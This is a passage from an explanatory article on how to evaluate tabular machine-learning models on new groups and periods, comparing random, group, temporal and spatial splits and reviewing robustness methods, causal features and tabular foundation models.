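If a forty-first school signs up for next year, the company needs the last figure. The group split alone underestimates the error, because the model can learn how hard each year's exam was from the other schools' rows. If exams varied more than schools, the temporal split would instead give a larger error than the group split.

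The company can split by school and year at once by withholding ten schools and the final year. It trains on the first four years at the other 30 schools, which is 60% of the data, and tests on the final year at the ten withheld schools, which is 5%. In the remaining 35%, the final year at the 30 training schools gives a temporal test of the same model, and the earlier years at the ten withheld schools give a group test.

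*Beyond IID* (2026), which introduces BeyondArena, a benchmark of 142 datasets, describes two analysts who need different splits of the same card transactions. Alice looks for fraud among past transactions, so the rows she needs to classify come from the same period as her training rows, and a random split suits her. Bob wants to stop fraud as it happens. A random split would overstate his model's performance, because it could train on transactions later than the ones it is tested on.

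### TabReD and the case for temporal splits

Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2025), in *TabReD*, argue that most industrial uses of tabular data need temporal splits and that academic benchmarks neglect them. They examined 100 datasets from earlier benchmarks. At least 53 probably drift over time, but only 15 of those have the timestamps that a temporal split requires. By their count, all fifteen TableShift tasks need a temporal split and eight could have one, but none uses it. (They also looked for leaks and found eleven datasets with them. They list none in TableShift, despite the columns for hints and attempts in ASSISTments.)

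Their own benchmark, TabReD, has eight datasets with timestamps. Four come from Kaggle competitions and cover home insurance sales, shop offers, loan defaults and Moscow house prices. The other four come from production systems at a large technology company and cover restaurant cooking times, grocery deliveries, car journeys and temperatures. The datasets have a median of 261 features and about 7 million rows, which the researchers sampled down.

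To isolate the effect of the split, Rubachev and colleagues shuffled the rows and divided them again into training, validation and test sets of the same sizes. The table gives each method's average improvement over a plain neural network. Number embeddings are a richer way of feeding numeric features into a network. TabR is a network that looks up similar training rows before making a prediction.

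| Method | Random split | Temporal split |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | +2.02% | +0.91% |
| Several networks with number embeddings, averaged | +0.96% | +1.28% |
| TabR | +0.60% | −2.78% |
| One network with number embeddings | +0.47% | +0.61% |
| Several plain networks, averaged | +0.28% | +0.67% |
| Plain network with augmented data and an extra training task | −0.47% | −1.98% |

When time-based splits replace random ones, XGBoost drops from first place to second, and TabR from third to last. Rubachev and colleagues suggest that XGBoost may do better on random splits by exploiting information that leaks across time. TabR relies on training rows being informative about test rows, which is more likely when some training rows date from almost the same moment as the test rows. Most of TabR's change comes from the temperature data, so that result is less general than the rankings suggest. The XGBoost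 result is better supported because its lead shrinks on most of the datasets, though only by about one percentage point.

Rubachev and colleagues distinguish TabReD's shifts from those in TableShift, which they call more "extreme". TabReD's data drift gradually, and a developer can use the timestamps to see how far each training row is from the present. A bank with five years of loans can see whether defaults have been rising, and how fast. Data from forty schools also show how much schools differ, but schools have no natural order that would place a new one next to one already in the data. I think the distinction is fair, though change over time is not always gradual. One of the temporal splits in *When to Trust a PFN* falls at the Lehman collapse, after which euro-zone interest rates and consumer confidence shifted abruptly, and the earlier rows would have given a developer little sign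 of this.

A temporal split also usually tests only one period, a weakness that millions of rows can hide. For restaurant cooking times, TabReD's validation and test rows together run from about 21 December to 3 January, so the test partly measures how well models predict during the New Year holidays. For loan defaults, the models' errors fell over the test period even though the data were drifting, which can happen if later loans are easier to predict. BeyondArena repeats its temporal splits at several earlier cut-off dates, as long as at least half of the data remain for training.

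The choice between a random and a group split can change rankings just as much. *Beyond IID* tried random splits on two of BeyondArena's grouped datasets and compared the model rankings with those from group splits, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The values were 0.49 and 0.60, so if there were no ties, about a quarter of the pairs of models swapped places in one dataset and a fifth in the other. The τ between the two columns of the TabReD table is 0.43, counting the plain network as a seventh method. Two datasets are too few to show how often this happens, but a developer who uses a random split to pick a model for new schools could well pick the wrong one.

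### How accurate the estimates are

Someone deciding whether to use a model at all also needs a roughly accurate estimate of its performance. Researchers can check the estimate by keeping one more group out of the whole process and treating it as the real deployment.

In *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024) compared two ways of estimating how well a model would do on data from a new source. They used 103,438 electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, from three Chinese sources, one American source and one mainly German source. They set one source aside and made both estimates from the other four. Four-fold cross-validation shuffles the recordings from all four sources together and withholds a quarter at a time. Leave-source-out cross-validation, the same design as internal-external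 validation, withholds each source in turn. The researchers then trained a model on all four sources and measured its actual ROC-AUC on the fifth. They repeated the whole procedure with each of the five sources set aside in turn.

The table shows how far the estimated ROC-AUC was from the actual one. Bias is the average error (positive means too optimistic), and spread is the standard deviation of the errors. The overall error is √(bias² + spread²).

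| Model | Four-fold: bias | Spread | Overall error | Leave-source-out: bias | Spread | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual network | +0.112 | 0.113 | 0.159 | −0.006 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
| Transformer | +0.040 | 0.026 | 0.048 | −0.030 | 0.034 | 0.045 |
| Logistic regression | +0.047 | 0.041 | 0.062 | +0.001 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| XGBoost | +0.068 | 0.033 | 0.076 | +0.004 | 0.026 | 0.026 |

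Four-fold cross-validation was too optimistic for every model. Leave-source-out had much less bias but a wider spread for three of the four models. Its overall error was smaller for every model, though only very slightly for the transformer.

Five sources are too few to establish that leave-source-out is unbiased. If the five errors are treated as independent, a 95% interval for its bias with the residual network runs from about −0.18 to +0.16. Leinonen and colleagues cite a better reason to believe it, a proof by Geras and Sutton that the method gives an unbiased estimate of performance on a new source. However, the estimate applies to a model trained on one source fewer than the final model, so it should slightly underestimate the final model's performance.

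The exam example shows how much this matters. With k schools in training, the model's guess for a new school is the average of k school levels, which has an error variance of 36/k. Leave-school-out tests models trained on k − 1 schools, so it overstates the squared error by

36/(k − 1) − 36/k = 36 / (k(k − 1))

With two schools, it would give a typical error of 13.5 points when the true figure is 12.8. With four schools, the figures are 12.5 and 12.4, and with forty the difference is too small to notice. The noise shrinks much more slowly than this bias. With four schools, the estimate would vary by about 1.5 points depending on which four the company had, more than ten times the bias. For a tester with only a few hospitals, an unusual sample is therefore a bigger concern than a pessimistic estimate.

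### The dispute over maps

Ecologists have argued for years about whether withholding groups makes a test fairer or just harder. They typically measure a quantity such as forest biomass at a few hundred places, train a model on climate and satellite data, and predict the rest of the map. Nearby places tend to be alike, so under a random split most test points have a similar training point close by. The choice of split can determine whether a map looks useful. *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling* (Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer, 2026) cites a biomass map of central Africa that explained either 53% or 14% of the variation, depending on how the researchers tested it.

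In *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure*, Roberts, Bahn and colleagues (2017) recommend withholding whole blocks, such as regions, periods or animals. In one case, they used satellite tracking of 43 female elk in Alberta to predict which places elk prefer. The model looked outstanding when each elk's positions were spread over all the folds. When the researchers withheld whole elk, the model did notably worse and its scores varied much more. The scores fell no further when elk in different folds also had separate home ranges, so the researchers concluded that the individual animal was the right unit to withhold.

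Roberts and colleagues also warn that blocks can make a test too hard. Withholding the whole north of a country removes the cold places from training, so the model has to extrapolate to temperatures outside its training range, even if the finished map needs no such extrapolation.

This objection is central to *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy* (Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues, 2021). Wadoux and colleagues treated an existing biomass map of part of the Amazon basin as the truth, so they could calculate any model's real error. They drew 500 points from the map, trained a model on 28 features, estimated its error in several ways, and repeated this 500 times. Ordinary random cross-validation was nearly unbiased when the points were placed at random or on a regular grid, but it underestimated the error when they were clustered. The two spatial methods overestimated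 the error in every case, and the worst was the one that removed all training points within 350 km of each test point. Wadoux and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using spatial cross-validation to judge maps and instead measure a new random sample of places from the whole area.

Much of this dispute arises because the researchers have different deployments in mind. Wadoux and colleagues wanted to estimate the average error over the region that supplied the training points. Roberts and colleagues require blocks when the model will be used in a new region, but accept that a random split can be fair if the model will only make predictions within the same places and times. However, they also recommend blocks wherever the data have this kind of structure, and the Amazon experiment is good evidence against such a broad rule.

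Linnenbrink and colleagues reran the experiment with two more layouts, one that left parts of the area unsampled and one in which the model had to predict an entirely separate region. They describe a continuum from predicting between training points to predicting far from them. Their preferred method, which Linnenbrink helped to develop, measures how far the prediction locations are from the nearest training points, then chooses folds that put test points at similar distances from the training data. It gave reliable estimates in three of the four layouts. The exception was the separate region, where every form of cross-validation was too optimistic, including the spatial kind that Wadoux and colleagues had found too pessimistic. If the new region has conditions that occur nowhere in the data, no way of dividing the data can reproduce them.

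### What carries over to schools and hospitals

Withholding schools gives too pessimistic an estimate of performance if the model will only serve schools already in the data. Leinonen and colleagues make the same point about hospitals that build a model together for their own use, a case where ordinary cross-validation is suitable.

Many models are used on both familiar and new groups. Suppose a district has 200 schools of equal size and uses a model trained on data from 30 of them in every school. Then 15% of students will be at familiar schools and 85% at new ones. In the exam example, ignoring year-to-year changes in the exam itself, the average squared error is 0.15 × 100 + 0.85 × 145 = 138, for a typical error of 11.8 points. A random split would give an estimate of 10.0 points and a group split 12.0. This calculation assumes that the 30 schools resemble the other 170. If they volunteered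 because they had good computers and keen teachers, both estimates could be too optimistic.

The remedy Wadoux and colleagues propose works here too. The district could pick some of the 170 schools at random, collect outcomes from their students and score the model on them. This is the only approach that doesn't depend on the original schools being typical. It takes more work than rearranging old data, but a district about to use a model in 200 schools can probably manage to check it in ten.

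Distance is harder to define between hospitals than between points on a map, because two hospitals in the same street may treat quite different patients. Testers can instead measure distance in the features, as Linnenbrink and colleagues also suggest for maps, and this needs no outcomes from the new hospital. Leinonen and colleagues tried a simpler check by training a model to guess the source of each electrocardiogram. It was right 97% of the time, compared with 42% for always naming the largest source. When sources are this easy to tell apart, there is good reason to distrust a random split. The check doesn't show how much performance will fall, though, because the differences may have nothing to do with the diagnosis.

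The elk study suggests a way to choose the unit: a tester can try withholding classes, then schools, then districts. If the score is lower for withheld schools than for withheld classes, but doesn't fall further for withheld districts, the school is probably a large enough unit. The comparison between schools and districts will be very noisy, however, if there are few districts.

### Fewer groups, and the problem of tuning

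Group splits make estimates less precise, because of the design effect, and leave less data for training. A tester who withholds one of four hospitals trains on only three, and the withheld one may be the only rural hospital. Roberts and colleagues suggest retraining on all the groups once testing is over. Nobody can then test the final model on a withheld group, but it should do slightly better than the estimate. Alternatively, the tester can keep the models from all the folds and average their predictions. The test scores then apply to models that are in use, though each model learned from less data.

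The validation rows used for tuning can come from the training groups or from other withheld groups. Gardner and colleagues used the training groups, which can favour settings that help a model recognise individual schools. Suppose one setting scores 82% at known schools and 70% at new ones, while another scores 79% and 74%. In-distribution validation would select the first setting, even though the second works better at new schools.

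Two results support withholding groups for tuning as well. Roberts and colleagues simulated body sizes for 50 related species and used each cross-validation method to choose a model's complexity. Random cross-validation found the right complexity in at most 18% of runs and tended to select overly complex models, while blocked versions did well. In *Beyond IID*, across grouped and temporal datasets combined, every model did better on average when the validation split matched the test split, although the ranking of the models stayed the same.

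*Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (Cai and Ye, 2025) seems to find the opposite for temporal data. Cai and Ye kept TabReD's later test rows but chose the validation rows at random from the earlier period, instead of using the latest ones. The models improved on average, mainly because validating on the latest rows removes the rows most like the future from training. However, their results became less stable. Cai and Ye also found that the latest rows can differ from the earlier ones by less than the test rows do, which makes them a biased guide to the test. They propose a temporal split with less delay between training and test rows, which does about as well as random validation and is more stable.

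Both findings can be right. BeyondArena divides the training period into intervals and validates on each in turn. For the standard models, it then averages the resulting models, nearly all of which have trained on the latest rows. Cai and Ye compared random validation with a single temporal split, in which no model trained on those rows. The equivalent for schools is to rotate the validation schools, or to retrain on all of them after tuning, so that every school is used for training.

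The schools used for tuning must not also supply the final score, because the tester has picked the settings that suited them. The thorough solution is a nested split, which sets aside some schools for the final test, then holds out each group of the remaining schools in turn to compare settings. With ten outer folds, eight inner folds and 25 settings, this requires training a model 2,000 times. That may take an afternoon for XGBoost on a modest table, but it could be impractical for a large neural network. BeyondArena, which tries 25 settings for each of its standard models, took about 16 years of computing time and cost roughly $50,000.

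### Choosing a split

The table uses schools, but the same choices apply to hospitals, lenders or states.

| Where the model will be used | How to split the data |
|---|---|
| More records of the same students, at the same schools and in the same years | Random rows |
| New students at the same schools, in the same years | Random students, with all of a student's rows kept together |
| The same schools next year | Train on earlier years and test on later ones, with several cut-off dates if possible |
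| New schools of a familiar kind, in years the data cover | Withhold each school in turn |
| New schools next year | Withhold schools and the latest year together |
| A new kind of school | Withhold each kind in turn, and expect a very uncertain answer |
| A whole district, with only some schools in the data | Test on a new random sample of the district's schools; failing that, weight the scores for known and new schools by their share of students |

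## Which models do best on groups they have not seen

The standard tree programs did best on new groups when Gardner and colleagues compared 19 methods on TableShift, and no other method consistently beat them. These three programs (XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost) build many decision trees. Of the other 16 methods, one is a plain neural network, five are neural networks designed for tables, and ten are training methods meant to make a model more robust, mostly to new groups. For each task, the researchers divided each method's OOD accuracy by the best OOD accuracy any method achieved. CatBoost averaged 99.4%, compared with 96.2% for Group DRO and 91.0% for IRM, two robustness methods explained below.

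These percentages make weak methods look better than they are. Always predicting the more common training label would score about 74% on ASSISTments, 78% on College Scorecard and 99% on Diabetes, so 91% is not close to the best. Group DRO and IRM need at least two training groups, which only ten of the fifteen tasks have, so their averages do not cover the same tasks as CatBoost's.

Some robustness methods narrowed the shift gap, but mainly by lowering in-distribution (ID) accuracy. Suppose a standard model scores 80% at known schools and 70% at new ones, and a robust model scores 74% and 70%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 4, but the robust model is less accurate at known schools and no more accurate at new ones. Methods designed for changes in the base rate often lowered accuracy on both known and new groups.

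The comparison is a little unfair to the robustness methods, because Gardner and colleagues applied them to plain neural networks. A plain network without a robustness method is therefore a better baseline for Group DRO than CatBoost is. They also tried combining robustness methods with networks designed for tables, but these early trials did not change the overall results.

The result matches earlier work on images. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) tested nine algorithms on seven datasets with three ways of choosing the settings. With careful tuning, standard training, which minimizes the average error on the training data, did as well as any of the special methods. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method for new domains is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings, since nobody can tune it on the domain where they will use it.

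### How Group DRO and IRM work

**Group DRO** (group distributionally robust optimization) trains a model to do well on its worst training group. It gives every group a weight and repeats three steps:

1. Measure the model's loss (a score for how wrong its predictions are) on each group.
2. Raise the weights of the groups with high losses, and rescale all the weights to sum to one.
3. Adjust the model to reduce the weighted loss.

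For example, suppose three schools start with equal weights and have losses of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8. A common rule multiplies each weight by e^(step size × loss). With a step size of 1, the weights become 27%, 29% and 44% after rescaling, so the model's next adjustment depends more on the third school than on either of the others.

If L_k is the loss on group k, a new group that is a mixture of the training groups with shares q_k has loss

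Σ_k q_k · L_k ≤ max_k L_k

so reducing the worst loss protects the model against any change in the groups' proportions. But a new school is not usually a mixture of old schools, and the inequality says nothing about a school where students behave differently. The worst training school may also have a high loss only because its data are noisy, as with the New York police stops, where training on the worst-served groups did not help.

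**IRM** (invariant risk minimization) tries to make a model use only patterns that hold equally in every training group. Let L_d(w) be the loss on group d after multiplying the model's log odds by w. Training then minimizes

Σ_d [ L_d(1) + λ · (slope of L_d at w = 1)² ]

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The slope is zero if the group would gain nothing from stronger or weaker predictions.

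If having a certain textbook raised the log odds of a right answer by 2 at one school and by 0 at another, standard training would estimate an effect of about 1. Predictions would then improve at the first school if the effect were doubled and at the second if it were removed, so both slopes differ from zero and the model is penalized. A model that ignores the textbook avoids this penalty. A feature with the same effect at both schools would not add to the penalty.

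The penalty is also zero for a model that gives every student a 50% chance, because its log odds are always zero and multiplying them by w changes nothing. A large λ can therefore push a model towards such useless predictions, which may be one reason for IRM's poor average.

### Whether causes transfer better than other features

IRM comes from the broader idea that causes should have the same effects everywhere, while other correlations may not hold everywhere. If smoking causes diabetes in one population, it should do so in another. Nastl and Hardt tested this idea directly by choosing features by hand. They used 14 tasks from TableShift and added two, one on the use of medical care and one on poverty.

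They consulted published research and a medical practitioner to sort the features of each task. For diabetes, which has 25 features and withholds racial groups, the categories were:

- Causal (4 features): education, former smoking, sex and marital status. These almost certainly affect diabetes, and diabetes is unlikely to affect them.
- Arguably causal (17, including the four above): obesity, diet, exercise and others that may affect diabetes but may also change because of it.
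- Anti-causal (6): high blood pressure, heart disease, health insurance and others that diabetes affects.

They then trained the same range of models on each set of features, with 50 settings per method, and tested them on the old and new groups. In all 16 tasks, models with all the features had the best accuracy on both the old and new groups, up to sampling error. The larger set of arguably causal features likewise did at least as well as the strictly causal set.

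Restricting the models to causal features did not narrow the shift gap either. In seven tasks, the gap was significantly smaller with all the features. It was smaller with the causal features only in ICU Mortality, where the causal models predicted the more common outcome for everyone.

Adding anti-causal features, which are consequences of the outcome, to the causal features improved accuracy on the new groups in all five tasks that had them. In the diabetes task, for example, high blood pressure is a warning sign in every racial group, even if the strength of the link varies. Models that used only anti-causal features were no better than a constant predictor on the old groups in any of the five tasks, and in two tasks they did extremely badly on the new groups.

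IRM and four similar methods look for causal patterns automatically. In the eight tasks where they could run, they never did better than standard models trained on the arguably causal features. Algorithms that try to discover causes from the data alone rarely identified any.

The size of the feature sets explains part of these results. Only 4 of the 23 income features count as causal, and only 5 of the 7,491 in each intensive-care task. In seven of the 16 tasks, models restricted to causes essentially predicted the more common outcome for everyone. Such a model tests whether a few causes are enough for prediction, and its shift gap is just the change in the base rate. The arguably causal sets make a better test because they are much larger, but they also gave no advantage, and their shift gaps were indistinguishable from those of the full sets in 15 tasks.

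The one exception was in ASSISTments, where removing the column for the skill a problem practises, such as rounding, improved accuracy at the withheld schools. Nastl and Hardt could not explain this, since the skill surely affects whether a student gets the answer right. The ten withheld schools are so small that a few classes working on one unusual topic might account for the improvement.

Nastl and Hardt do not think their results contradict the theory. Under that theory, a model that uses only causes has the smallest worst-case error over arbitrarily large changes in the features, provided that the table records every direct cause and the causes work the same way in the new group. When the groups differ only mildly, a model that also uses other correlations can do better. In Nastl and Hardt's simulations, the causal features did better only after a strong shift. They conclude that advocates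 of causal methods now need to find real datasets on which these methods help. They suggest two candidates, one of which is predicting hospital deaths after a change in the clinical record system.

They also suggest why using all the features might work. If people with the same features have the same chance of the outcome in every group, and the groups cover the same feature values, then the best possible rule is the same in every group, and it makes sense to use all the features to approximate it as closely as possible. This may well explain the tasks with small gaps. It is a poor explanation for income in California and Puerto Rico, where most of the loss came from a changed relation between features and outcome.

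### Whether better ID accuracy brings better OOD accuracy

Across all their tasks and methods, Gardner and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between a model's accuracy on familiar groups and its accuracy on new ones. They concluded that improving the first is likely to improve the second. If so, a developer could choose a model for a new school by comparing candidates on data from the old ones.

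But much of that correlation comes from comparing easy tasks with hard ones. Even the constant predictor, which learns nothing from the features, has a correlation of 0.90 between its ID and OOD accuracies across seven tasks (ASSISTments, College Scorecard, HELOC, Childhood Lead, Sepsis, ICU Mortality and Hospital Readmission). A developer choosing between models needs the correlation within one task. The table gives it for three tasks, calculated from the accuracies in the earlier sections, which list only five of the methods for each of the first two tasks.

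| Task | Methods compared | Correlation between ID and OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| College Scorecard | 5 | 0.996 |
| ASSISTments | 5 | 0.44 |
| HELOC | 12 | −0.02 |

For College Scorecard, each extra point of ID accuracy came with about three extra points on the withheld types of college. For HELOC, higher ID accuracy did not go with higher accuracy on the withheld borrowers. If we leave out LightGBM, which had an unusually bad ID score, the correlation in HELOC is −0.99, because the two models that did best on the withheld borrowers scored slightly below the constant predictor on the ID borrowers. With only 278 ID test rows, these differences amount to a few borrowers, but a developer who picked the model with the highest ID accuracy would still have picked one that turned nearly everyone down.

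Researchers call a strong positive correlation of this kind **accuracy on the line**, since the models fall along a line when plotted. It is common in image benchmarks. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that benchmarks with this pattern cannot show whether a model relies on spurious correlations, which help on the training groups but may fail elsewhere.

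Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that learned to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays. Many of the patients already had a chest tube, which doctors insert as treatment, so the model could detect the tube instead of the condition. It would do well at any hospital whose images include treated patients, but could fail on undiagnosed patients.

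The same thing can happen with a table. Suppose one model predicts answers from students' past work and is 70% accurate at every school. A second model also uses the textbook, and is 80% accurate at the training schools. The results at a new school depend on how the textbook's link with right answers has changed:

| School | Past work only | Past work and textbook |
|---|---|---|
| Training schools | 70% | 80% |
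| New school where the link is a little weaker | 70% | 75% |
| New school where the link is reversed | 70% | 55% |

A benchmark that holds out only schools of the second kind would rank the textbook model first on both tests. It would give no credit to a method that removes the textbook's influence, even if that method might help at the third kind of school. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* argues that a test can detect the problem if the misleading correlations reverse in the new group, or become weak enough compared with the noise. In such a test, in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy should not be strongly positively correlated.

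Averages can also hide the problem within a single test set. Suppose 60% of the withheld rows come from places where the textbook model is 85% accurate, and 40% from places where it is 50% accurate. Its overall accuracy is 71%, so it beats the 70% model even though it is 20 points worse for 40% of the students.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, found subsets of widely used benchmarks in which models with higher in-distribution accuracy had lower out-of-distribution accuracy. A few of these subsets covered more than half of the test set. According to MIT IMES's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, the researchers trained thousands of models and looked for new examples that the best ones got wrong. They set aside the examples that models most often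 misclassified, to avoid mistaking difficult cases for spurious correlations.

A state agency mainly wants the most accurate model for the next state. If misleading correlations seldom reverse between real states, a benchmark of natural groups with no reversals is realistic, and the agency should use every feature. This is a good defence of Nastl and Hardt's practical advice, but it does not help a hospital that needs to know whether its model will fail on the rare patients for whom a correlation does reverse.

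A broken line also does not prove that a model relies on spurious correlations. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows that noisy data and irrelevant features can be enough to make the correlation negative. In HELOC, most models had learned to predict the more common outcome, which is probably why the line broke.

Methods for removing a spurious correlation may help only slightly, even on a benchmark where the correlation is obvious. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) uses images of digits whose colour is a misleading clue. With 500 training images, IRM scored 72% on the new data, standard training 69%, and a model given only grey images 82%. With 2,000 images, the scores were 91%, 90% and 93% respectively. The paper argues that these methods can help most when the misleading signal is simple and changes a lot between groups, and less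 when the changes are subtle and involve many features.

The audit by Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues covered images and text, so it does not show how many tabular benchmarks have the problem. College Scorecard seems unable to reveal it, but ASSISTments may do so, because its records of hints and attempts seem to identify wrong answers much less well at the withheld schools. However, all eleven methods that Gardner and colleagues ran on ASSISTments, including the five in the table, had access to those columns, and none scored above 60% at the withheld schools. Testing the same methods with and without the columns would show how much relying on them lowers scores at those schools.

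### Models that read the training table

Since 2023, tabular foundation models have become serious competitors to tree-based models. Most of the tables used to pretrain them are artificial. To predict a row in a new table, such a model usually takes the labelled training rows as input along with that row, without updating its parameters.

TabPFN, one of the best known, does this by comparing rows. It gives each training row an attention weight, and the weights sum to one. In its third version, the predicted chance of an outcome is the total weight on the training rows with that outcome. If past borrowers who repaid get 70% of the weight for a new borrower, the model predicts a 70% chance of repayment.

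There is no obvious reason for such a model to be robust to new groups. *When to Trust a PFN* explains that in nearly all the artificial tables used to train these models, the rows to predict come from the same distribution as the rows with known outcomes. The training therefore covers few kinds of shift, even though it includes many kinds of table.

*Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, the July 2026 study of nine models described earlier, found that ROC-AUC fell by 0.003 to 0.060 from familiar to withheld groups on three TableShift tasks. The drops were largest for Childhood Lead and smallest for Voting, where most models scored 0.88 to 0.90 on familiar regions. The TabPFN models generally scored highest, but on HELOC the two versions of TabICL did best on withheld borrowers despite only moderate scores on familiar ones.

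The comparison covers only three tasks, and two of the models were too demanding to run on Voting, which leaves 25 results. The ID tests for HELOC and Childhood Lead have only about 71 and 43 positive rows, so an ROC-AUC on either has a standard error of roughly 0.04. A drop of 0.060 could therefore be mostly noise in the ID score. Repeating each run with five random seeds, as the study did, does not reduce this noise if the test rows stay the same. The study's Voting task has 4,694 ID test rows, nine times as many as in Gardner and colleagues' results, so scores from the two studies may not be comparable.

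The study also examines whether training a foundation model on real tables instead of artificial ones helps. It reports average drops of 0.019 for models trained on real data, 0.015 for mixed data and 0.012 for artificial data, and concludes that the training data are not the main factor. But the grouping of the models is doubtful. The "real" group consists of four versions of TabPFN and a model called TabFM, yet the paper describes TabFM as trained on hundreds of millions of artificial datasets. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) describes TabPFN as trained on artificial data too. The "mixed" group contains only Mitra, which was trained on a mix of artificial tables generated in two ways. The three averages therefore do not show whether real training data help.

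The paper's conclusions say that every model got worse on the withheld group, but its comparison by training data mentions a few that improved slightly. *When to Trust a PFN* found larger exceptions. Accuracy rose on the new group in two of its seven tabular splits, by 9.4 points in one of them. It fell by less than 5 points in another three, and by 15.6 and 83.5 points in the remaining two.

### Adapting a foundation model to rare groups

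Kim and colleagues studied groups that are present in the training table but rare. In their simulation, two groups each made up 45% of the training rows and the other two 5% each, while all four were equally common in the test data. TabPFN's accuracy averaged about 66% across the groups but was 31% on the worst one.

The attention weights suggest why. For a typical row from a common group, 97% of the attention went to training rows from the same group. For a row from a rare group, 23% did, so the model based its prediction mainly on people from other groups.

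Their remedy, published in October 2026, combines TabPFN with Group DRO. It does not need to know the real groups:

1. Use TabPFN's internal description of each training row to sort the rows with each outcome into clusters, and treat the clusters as groups.
2. Apply Group DRO to these groups, changing only a small part of the model that affects the attention weights.

This changes 0.016% of TabPFN's parameters and takes about 24 seconds per dataset. In the simulation, a rare row's attention to its own group rose from 23% to 56%. A second version replaces the clusters with several predictions, each based on a different part of the training table, and trains for the worst mixture of them.

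The table compares both versions with other methods. GEORGE is an older method that also applies Group DRO to clusters, but with an ordinary neural network. The first two result columns are averages over five standard datasets, and the last two are averages over three transfers of an income model between Arizona, Massachusetts and Michigan. "Mean" is the average of the accuracies on four groups, and "worst" is the lowest of the four.

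| Method | Five datasets: mean | Worst | New states: mean | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 72.9% | 46.0% | 78.2% | 64.3% |
| TabPFN | 73.8% | 47.9% | 78.2% | 64.2% |
| TabPFN, ordinary fine-tuning | 73.9% | 48.0% | 78.1% | 64.3% |
| GEORGE | 72.7% | 62.9% | 73.6% | 62.9% |
| TabPFN with Group DRO on clusters | 79.3% | 72.6% | 78.5% | 68.3% |
| TabPFN with worst-case mixtures | 79.1% | 69.3% | 79.2% | 71.9% |

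Without adaptation, TabPFN and XGBoost performed equally well in new states, so TabPFN's reading of the table as context gave no visible advantage there. Ordinary fine-tuning, which adjusts the whole model to reduce its average error, made almost no difference, but training for the worst case improved results.

The 25-point gain on the worst group depends on how Kim and colleagues define the groups. Each group combines a yes-or-no attribute with the outcome, so one group might be women with high incomes. If high incomes are rare, a model with a 50% threshold will often miss them, and the worst group will usually be one with the rarer outcome.

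Suppose a model is right about 95% of people with low incomes and 50% of those with high incomes, in every demographic group. If the groups are split by income as well, mean accuracy is 72.5% and worst-group accuracy is 50%. If lowering the threshold for predicting a high income changed the two figures to 80% and 79%, the mean would rise to 79.5% and the worst group to 79%, although the model would still rank people in the same order. These gains resemble the published ones. The main results do not include a TabPFN with only its threshold changed, so they do not show how much the new attention weights add.

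The results for Massachusetts fit this explanation. High and low incomes are probably closer to equally common in this rich state, so a new threshold would have less to correct. Within Massachusetts, TabPFN's worst-group accuracy was already 77.0%, and the two adapted versions lowered it to 70.9% and 72.8%. They also did worse than plain TabPFN when Kim and colleagues trained them on data from Massachusetts and tested them on data from Michigan.

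Only the state transfers involve a new group in the sense of a group split. Three transfers among three states are too few to show that adaptation helps with new states in general, though an average gain of 4 to 8 points for the worst group is encouraging.

### Warning when a model is failing

*When to Trust a PFN*, from November 2026, takes a different approach by trying to detect failure in a new group before anyone knows the outcomes there. It compares the new rows with an "anchor", a set of labelled rows from the training groups:

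1. Briefly retrain the last part of the foundation model to predict the anchor's outcomes correctly while contradicting its own original predictions for the new rows.
2. Measure the loss on the anchor afterwards.
3. Repeat this many times with familiar rows in place of the new ones.
4. Raise an alarm if the loss with the new rows is lower than in 95% of those repeats.

The test works because the anchor contains rows similar to the familiar ones, so a model that contradicts its own predictions on familiar rows does worse on the anchor. If the new rows are very different, the model can contradict its own predictions on them and still do well on the anchor.

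The researchers tested the method on 14 datasets, seven of them tabular, and counted a shift as harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 points. Two of the tabular shifts were harmful. The method raised an alarm in every test of one and in 71% of tests of the other, which split heart patients by hospital. On the five harmless tabular shifts, it raised false alarms in an average of 58% of tests with TabPFN and 56% with TabICL. An agency that used it to decide when to collect new data would often do so unnecessarily. Across all 14 datasets, the method still balanced missed failures and false alarms better than the 15 other detectors in the study.

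The method also leaves out pure changes in the base rate or in the relation between features and outcome. It uses only features, so it cannot detect when people with the same recorded features have different outcomes. Liu and colleagues found that such changes caused most of the large losses they measured between single states, so an agency that moves an income model to a new state would still need some outcome data from that state.

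The researchers also tested a version of TabPFN trained on artificial data that change over time, which should have prepared it for shift. On the new groups, it was 1.4 points less accurate on average than the ordinary version, and 2.2 points less accurate on the harmful shifts. Its designers intended it for gradual change over time, so a model trained on artificial data in which schools or hospitals differ from one another might do better.
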